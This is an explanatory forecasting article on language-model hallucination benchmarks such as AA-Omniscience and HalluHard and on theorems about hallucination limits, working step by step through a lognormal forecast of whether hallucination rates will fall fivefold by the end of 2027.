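More computing power doesn't necessarily make a model better at rejecting nonsensical questions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) describes BullshitBench, a set of 100 such questions, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 clearly rejected about 45% of them, compared with about 35% for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power per answer.

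### Is hallucination inevitable?

People who say hallucination can never be removed often rely on a theorem by Kalai and Vempala. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what they ate for lunch, which nobody can work out from other facts.

The theorem builds on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample of obituaries appear only once in the sample, then about 20% of future obituaries will contain a birthday that the sample lacks. A model that learns from this sample and imitates it well should also produce an unseen birthday about 20% of the time. But the model has no way to distinguish the true unseen birthdays from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

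Kalai and Vempala call a model "calibrated" if the statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often in real text. With a probability of at least 99%, they show,

hallucination rate ≥ s − m − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7 / √n,

where s is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, m is the model's miscalibration and n is the number of training documents. The ratio counts the possible statements of that kind.

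The bound assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, that each contains at most one such fact, and that none contains an error. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in text. Kalai and Vempala can relax the last two conditions, but that may weaken the bound. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

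The original formula says nothing about birthdays on their own. There are 364 false dates for each true one, so the third term is 300 / 364, or 82%, and the bound is negative. The newer theorem by Kalai and colleagues handles such cases and includes questions and abstentions. For birthdays it gives

hallucination rate ≥ s − m − 2 / 364 − (35 + 6 ln n) / √n.

With a billion training examples, s = 20% and perfect calibration, the rate must be at least about 19%.

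That floor is high, but it applies only to a model that imitates its training text. A model that outputs "I don't know" whenever it would have produced an unseen birthday makes no errors, but it no longer matches the text, because real obituaries give those birthdays. Its miscalibration m is now about 20%, which cancels s and removes the floor. Kalai and colleagues give an even simpler example, a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, responds "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns deliberately made models less calibrated in this sense by concentrating their output on well-learned facts, and hallucination fell.

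Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. It doesn't apply to arithmetic or other facts that follow rules, and it doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times in training. Most published articles appear many times in training, so the theorem doesn't explain why a model invents references to them.

A system that knows only a fixed list of answers is of little use. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Abstaining therefore reduces errors but also loses some right answers, and how many it loses depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Post-training can make that confidence less reliable. On a multiple-choice exam,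 GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less closely afterwards.

This reply is right about general-purpose assistants, which will probably always make some errors if they are to be useful. But it doesn't establish a minimum rate. None of these theorems rules out the 2.2% rate at 59% accuracy on AA-Omniscience that the complete version of the opening question requires.

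### What could cut the rate fivefold within a year

More knowledge and more reasoning are unlikely on their own to reduce hallucination rates by the required factor. They typically cut rates on HalluHard by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, and three successive cuts of 1.3 would multiply to only 2.2.

Search could produce a sudden fivefold fall if a question allows it for the later model but not for the baseline. If both models have search, the baseline already includes the easiest gain, and further progress depends on the later model using its sources better.

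For the opening question, the fastest way to lower the hallucination rate is to have the model decline more questions, but the 59% accuracy floor makes this hard. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is already about 59%, and about 7% of the answers it gives are wrong. At the same accuracy, a 2.2% hallucination rate would require that share to fall to 1.5% or less. If Carbon's developers only trained it to decline more often, withholding even a few right answers would put it below the floor.

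A model that gets more questions right can withhold more answers and still meet the floor. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the version 1.1 questions right and about 22% wrong. A successor with the same knowledge could withhold up to 9 of those 68 points, or 13% of its right answers, but it would also have to eliminate 96% of its wrong ones. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini gave 65% fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and 8% fewer right ones. The successor would need to be much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer could train for this in one release, but nobody has shown a model that does it this well.

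Developers also have only a modest incentive to lower their hallucination rates. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 points to Artificial Analysis' overall index, 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. At constant accuracy, cutting the hallucination rate from 11% to 2.2% would add 5 × 0.088 = 0.44 points. A developer could gain the same amount by raising accuracy by 4.4 percentage points at a constant hallucination rate.

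The index even rewards fairly uncertain guesses. If A is accuracy and H is the AA-Omniscience rate, one more answer with a probability q of being right raises the index if

q × (10 − 5H / (1 − A)) > (1 − q) × 5 / (1 − A).

For Carbon, this is true when q is above about 58%. To get near 2.2%, a model would have to withhold many answers that are 60% or 80% likely to be right, and each one withheld would lower its index score. If the main leaderboards adopted penalties of 3 or 9 points and stated them in the instructions, withholding those answers would raise its score instead, and developers could respond in their next round of post-training.

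## A forecast worked from start to finish

The past declines, their causes and the resolution rules can be combined into one probability. The example is a variant of the complete question, with a 45% accuracy floor instead of 59% and a baseline taken in December:

> By 31 December 2027, will Artificial Analysis publish an AA-Omniscience v1.1 hallucination rate, for a publicly available model with at least 45% accuracy, that is at most one-fifth of the lowest such rate on 1 December 2026?

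The other rules stay the same. The winning model must be released after the baseline date, and if v1.1 results stop, the thresholds carry over to the new version or the question closes without an answer. Some of the numbers below are the author's own unsourced judgements. They are labelled "judgement" so that readers who disagree can substitute other values.

### The baseline

On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The baseline is 4% if Argon reaches 45% accuracy and probably 11% if it doesn't.

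Argon's launch results help a little. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports a hallucination rate of 15%, and Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports the same rate with 51% accuracy. Both figures are from version 1 of the benchmark. Argon's net score on version 1.1 implies an accuracy of at most about 48%, so it lost at least three points. It would miss the floor only if it lost more than six. That seems less likely than not, because Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy changed by only one point between versions.

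The baseline model must also be public. When Carbon came out, Google gave access only to cyber defenders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Carbon would therefore not have qualified for a baseline date of 1 November, but it does by December because Google opened it to other customers on 10 November.

That date comes from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which also lists seven other models that Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released between 9 and 18 November. One of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, is open only to approved organisations, so it can't set the baseline. Any of the other six could have a lower rate than the models on the 1 November list, so a forecaster should check the live page for them first.

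Without that check, the forecast needs two cases. In the first, with a probability of 75%, the baseline is about 4% or lower, either because Argon qualifies or because a November model does about as well. In the second, with a probability of 25%, the baseline is about 11%. Both probabilities are judgements. The corresponding targets are 0.8% and 2.2%.

The deadline is 13 months after 1 December 2026. A fivefold fall in that time requires a halving time of 13 / log2(5) = 5.6 months in both cases, but the number of wrong answers a model may give differs. At 48% accuracy, a rate of 0.8% means about 12 wrong answers in 3,000 questions, and a rate of 2.2% means about 34.

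### A curve for the reduction factor

Nobody knows the factor by which the rate will fall, so the forecast needs a distribution, meaning a probability for every possible factor. A lognormal distribution suits factors because it treats a doubling and a halving as equally large steps. It has two settings, the median m (the factor is as likely to be above m as below it) and the log spread s, which says how uncertain the factor is. The probability of a factor of at least k is

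P(factor at least k) = 1 − Normal((ln k − ln m) / s),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Normal(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Spreadsheets calculate it with the function NORM.S.DIST.

Take m = 2 and s = 0.7 as an illustration. For a fivefold fall, (ln 5 − ln 2) / 0.7 = 0.916 / 0.7 = 1.31. About 90% of the bell curve lies below 1.31, so the probability of a fall at least that large is about 10%. The same steps give 50% for a twofold fall and 1% for a tenfold one. Raising the factor from 5 to 10 therefore makes the event about nine times less likely.

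The curve also puts 16% on factors below 1, which would mean the rate had risen. The lowest rate on a list can't rise while the record-holding model stays on it, so the 16% stands for "no new record". This doesn't change the chance of a fivefold fall.

### Choosing m and s from past falls

The closest precedents are declines in the lowest hallucination rate among models above a fixed accuracy floor. The table of declines has two that cover a full year, one by a factor of 1.4 with a 20% floor and one by a factor of 1.5 with a 30% floor. Argon's launch figures add a third, which is more relevant because it uses the 45% floor. In late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest qualifying rate on version 1, at 60%. Ten months later, Argon had a rate of 15% on the same version, which is a decline by a factor of 4.0 and a halving time of five months.

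If this pace continued for 13 months, the rate would fall by a factor of 6.1 and the answer would be yes. At the pace of the other two, it would fall by a factor of only 1.4 or 1.6.

The geometric mean of the three 13-month factors is m = 2.4, and the standard deviation of their logarithms is s = 0.8. With these values, the chance of a fivefold fall is 18%.

Three precedents are very few, and weighting them equally is a judgement. The two slow ones ended in March 2026, and most of the fast one came later. A forecaster who thinks developers have since learned to train caution into capable models would choose a higher m, while one who sees Argon as a single cautious model from one company would choose a lower m. Most developers' own leading models barely improved over a year, but that is weaker evidence because only one developer needs to succeed.

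### Causes and expected releases

Many new models will come out before the deadline, and each is a chance for the rate to fall. TecAdmin's list includes new flagships from three big US companies within ten days. But releases were also frequent during the past year, so the three precedents already reflect their effect. Raising the probability because many models are coming would count that effect twice.

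A floor of 45% instead of 59% lets developers train models to decline more often. Carbon could withhold almost a quarter of its correct answers and still qualify. To reach 0.8%, it would then have to cut its wrong answers by 90%, from 135 to 13.

Developers still have little incentive to go that far, since a fall from 4% to 0.8% would add only 0.16 points to a model's overall index score. The lowest hallucination score could plausibly be a selling point, as Tom's Hardware suggests, but a company can advertise first place just as well with 3% as with 0.8%. On balance, the causes and the releases don't justify a change to m = 2.4 (judgement).

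### A baseline close to zero

A low baseline does justify a change, because faulty reference answers may cause some of the remaining errors. If 1% of the reference answers to the questions Argon attempts are false, they account for about 15 of its roughly 62 wrong answers.

Suppose models reduce their real errors by the historical factor of 2.4. The other 47 errors then fall to 20, the total falls from 62 to 35, and the published factor is 1.8. If 2% of the reference answers are false, the published factor is 1.4. A middle value of m = 1.6 is therefore reasonable for the 4% case (judgement), and it gives an 8% chance of a fivefold fall.

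Even 8% is too high, because a lognormal curve lets the rate get arbitrarily close to zero, and the benchmark may have a higher minimum. If 1% of the reference answers are false, a perfectly truthful model would score about 1.0% and miss the 0.8% target. The forecast for this case is therefore 4%, a judgement that halves the curve's figure. It isn't lower, because Artificial Analysis corrected some faulty questions for version 1.1, and because a model may repeat a mistake in a reference answer, and be marked correct, if it learned from the same publication as the agent that wrote the question.

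If Argon misses the accuracy floor and the baseline is 11%, a yes becomes much more likely. A model with Argon's caution and a few more points of accuracy would already cut the rate from 11% to 4%, a factor of 2.75. Such a model may not appear, but Google has good reason to make its models more accurate, and other developers have a year to copy its method. With m = 3 and s = 0.8 (judgement), the chance of a fivefold fall is 26%. False reference answers matter less here because the target allows about three times as many errors.

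Weighting the two cases gives

0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 26% = 9.5%,

or about 10%. More than two-thirds of this comes from the less likely case. Looking up Argon's accuracy would therefore improve the forecast more than any refinement of the curve.

### How much the choices matter

The table shows the probability of a fivefold fall for other values of m and s.

| Median factor m | s = 0.6 | s = 0.8 | s = 1.0 |
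|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 1.6 | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| 2.0 | 6% | 13% | 18% |
| 2.4 | 11% | 18% | 23% |
| 3.0 | 20% | 26% | 30% |

The spread matters most when the median is low, because a yes then requires an unusually large fall. At m = 1.3, increasing s from 0.6 to 1.0 raises the probability from 1% to 9%. At m = 3.0, the same change raises the probability by only about half of its original value.

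Keeping m = 2.4 in the 4% case, while still halving the result for faulty references, would raise the combined forecast from 10% to 13%. Using m = 2.0 instead of 3.0 in the 11% case would lower it from 10% to 6%.

### Will version 1.1 last until the deadline?

The forecast so far assumes that someone can measure the fall. If question sets change about once a year, as assumed earlier, version 1.1 has a 34% chance of lasting 13 months. The version history of Artificial Analysis' overall index suggests a lower chance. The index had ten tests in January 2026, and by the end of October the firm had dropped, replaced or revised all of them.

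The firm sometimes keeps running a test after removing it from the index. It removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June but continued to run it on new models. It dropped others, such as MMLU-Pro, from its active reporting. A 25% chance that the firm keeps publishing v1.1 results until the deadline seems about right (judgement).

If they stop, converting the thresholds takes five models with v1.1 rates below 20%. At least three qualified on 1 November, and more will probably follow. The firm would also have to test them on the new version. A conversion works half of the time (judgement), so the chance of a usable result is

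0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

A few more questions could end without a result because of a dispute or a fault on the page. The rules requiring a full entry and 30 days on the page should prevent most such cases, so subtracting 2.5 points is enough (judgement). That leaves a 60% chance that the question resolves and a 40% chance of annulment.

### Combining the two chances

Let p be the probability of the fall, v1 the chance that the question resolves if the fall happens, and v0 the chance that it resolves if the fall doesn't happen. The probability of a yes among questions that resolve is

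p × v1 / (p × v1 + (1 − p) × v0).

The firm's habit of replacing tests that have become too easy lowers v1, while the rule that an early yes stands raises it. If these effects cancel out and both chances are 60% (judgement), the formula returns the original 10%. The probabilities are then 6% for yes, 54% for no and 40% for annulment.

If v1 were 50% and v0 were 65%, the forecast would be 8%. If v1 were 75% and v0 were 60%, it would be 12%. Even a large difference between v1 and v0 moves the forecast by only about two points, much less than the baseline does.

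The final probability is 10%, with a range of 3% to 25% (judgement). A forecaster who confirms the 4% baseline and finds several false reference answers among the public questions would go down to 3%. One who finds that no public model with 45% accuracy had a rate below 11% on 1 December would go up to 25%.

### The same steps for HalluHard

HalluHard has far more room for a fall, since Fan and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking without web search. Suppose they test the leading models again in December 2026, and the question is whether the lowest rate without search will then fall fivefold within 13 months.

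The only usable estimate of pace comes from the drop between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, a factor of 1.2 in four months. If that pace continues for 13 months, m = 1.8. The spread, s = 0.6, is a judgement. It is lower than before because models rarely decline to answer HalluHard's open-ended questions, so a developer is less likely to produce a sudden drop by making a model more cautious. One pair of models from one company is weak evidence for either number.

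| | AA-Omniscience from 4% | AA-Omniscience from 11% | HalluHard without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| m and s | 1.6 and 0.8 | 3.0 and 0.8 | 1.8 and 0.6 |
| At least twofold | 39% | 69% | 43% |
| At least fivefold | 8% | 26% | 4% |
| At least tenfold | 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Fivefold, after allowing for faulty references or grading | 4% | 26% | 2% |

The last HalluHard figure is also half the curve's value. The halving is a judgement, based on the risk that the grader's false flags could hide a fivefold fall even from 53.8%. A lower baseline in December would make such a fall even harder to detect.

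A twofold fall is about as likely on HalluHard as on AA-Omniscience from a 4% baseline. A fivefold fall is unlikely on both, because a 4% rate on AA-Omniscience leaves little room for improvement and progress on HalluHard is slow. HalluHard's baseline is high enough to leave plenty of room, so a forecaster who looked only at the baseline would greatly overestimate the chance of a large fall there.

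The wording could still make the HalluHard question easy. If the baseline were 53.8% and the question did not exclude web search, Claude Opus 4.5's 30.2% with search would already be lower by a factor of 1.8. Models would need only a further factor of 2.8, and on the curve the chance of that is 23% instead of 4%. An old baseline would also make the question easier. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so a question that used its rate would allow 24 months for the fall. At the same pace the median factor would be 3.0, and with s = 0.8 the chance would be 26%, before any allowance for the grader.

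A result is also less certain to appear, because no firm tests every new model on HalluHard as part of its business. However, Fan and colleagues have published their code, and the test is fairly cheap to run. They report that the search calls needed to judge ten answers cost about $0.11 and that most of the remaining cost comes from the grading model. There is perhaps a 50% chance (judgement) that they will publish a comparable figure near the deadline. As before, this affects how often the question resolves more than it affects the forecast.

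### What should change the number

A forecast made in December needs regular updates, because the time left shrinks even if nothing else happens. With t months left, replace k with the factor that still separates the current record from the target. Then use

m(t) = m^(t/13) and s(t) = s × √(t/13).

The first formula assumes a constant pace. In the second, the spread shrinks more slowly than the time because good and bad months partly cancel out over a longer period. For the 4% baseline, with m = 1.6 and s = 0.8, the curve gives these probabilities before any allowance for faulty references:

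| Situation | Months left | Factor still needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 13 | 5 | 8% |
| Three months without a new record | 10 | 5 | 4% |
| Seven months without a new record | 6 | 5 | 0.5% |
| New record of 2% after seven months | 6 | 2.5 | 10% |
| New record of 1% after seven months | 6 | 1.25 | 50% |

Three months without change should therefore roughly halve the forecast. The forecast for the 11% case also falls, from 26% to 14%, and the combined forecast falls from 10% to about 5%. The cut should be a little larger if the leading developers all released models in those months and none came close to the target, and a little smaller if they released nothing.

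A new model matters only if it lowers the qualifying rate or comes close. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on Artificial Analysis' overall index in November with a score of 65. That ranking alone shouldn't change the forecast, since accuracy and the hallucination rate can rise together. But a model with 70% accuracy and a rate of 5% would be a reason to raise the forecast even if it didn't set a record, because its developer could make it more cautious and still keep its accuracy well above the floor.

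A new record can also provide evidence about the quality of the benchmark's reference answers. If a model reached 1% at 48% accuracy, it would have only about 16 wrong answers, so at most about 1% of the reference answers it was graded against could have caused a correct answer to be marked wrong. The forecaster could then remove most of the allowance for faulty references.

If Artificial Analysis announces a version 1.2, the forecaster should first check whether v1.1 results will continue. If they will, little changes. If not, the forecast should stay where it is until five suitable models have rates on both versions. The forecaster can then calculate the factor still needed from the converted target and the leading model's new rate. That factor could be very different from the old one, as Argon's rates on the two versions show.

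### Common errors

Many errors enter before the calculation, when a forecaster copies a rate from a news report. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time on AA-Omniscience v1.1, using data from 7 November. Six days earlier, the official list put Carbon's rate at 11%. The 4.2% is close to both the share of all questions that Carbon gets wrong, about 4.6%, and Argon's 4%, so Voss may have used the wrong denominator or the wrong model. A forecaster who started from 4.2% would set the target at 0.84% instead of 2.2%.

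A clearer case in the same article is its description of Grok 4.2 as hallucinating on roughly 22% of the questions. That figure is the model's AA-Omniscience rate, so the share of all questions it hallucinated on must be lower.

Reports of Argon's launch also disagree on GPT-6 Astra's rate. Engadget gives 54%, while Tom's Hardware gives 51%. Engadget may have printed GPT-6.1 Sol's figure twice, since it gives 54% for Sol too. Tom's Hardware calls Argon's rate the lowest among models with at least 45 points on the overall index, a threshold that is easy to misread as 45% accuracy.

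| Error | How it shows | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denominator | The report says "of the time" or "of questions", and the official list has a higher rate | Carbon's target becomes 0.84% instead of 2.2% |
| Copied figure | Two reports of the same test disagree, or two models share a rate | A fivefold target for Astra is 10.8% or 10.2% |
| Mixed versions | The rate drops in the month when the test changes | Argon seems to improve by a factor of 3.8 in a month |
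| Wrong floor | The minimum is in index points, not percent accuracy | The baseline may belong to a model that doesn't qualify |
| Old baseline | The baseline model came out long before the question opened | HalluHard's fivefold chance rises from 4% to 26% |
| Counting annulment as a no | The forecast falls whenever annulment becomes more likely | 10% becomes 6% |
| Spread too small | Large falls get almost no probability | With m = 1.6 and s = 0.3, a fivefold fall gets less than 0.01% |

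The last error is the hardest to notice, because a small spread looks like careful work. A simple check is to calculate the probability of the best precedent under the forecast. With m = 1.6 and s = 0.3, the drop by a factor of 4.0 from Opus 4.5 to Argon had a probability of about 0.1%, yet it happened in ten months.
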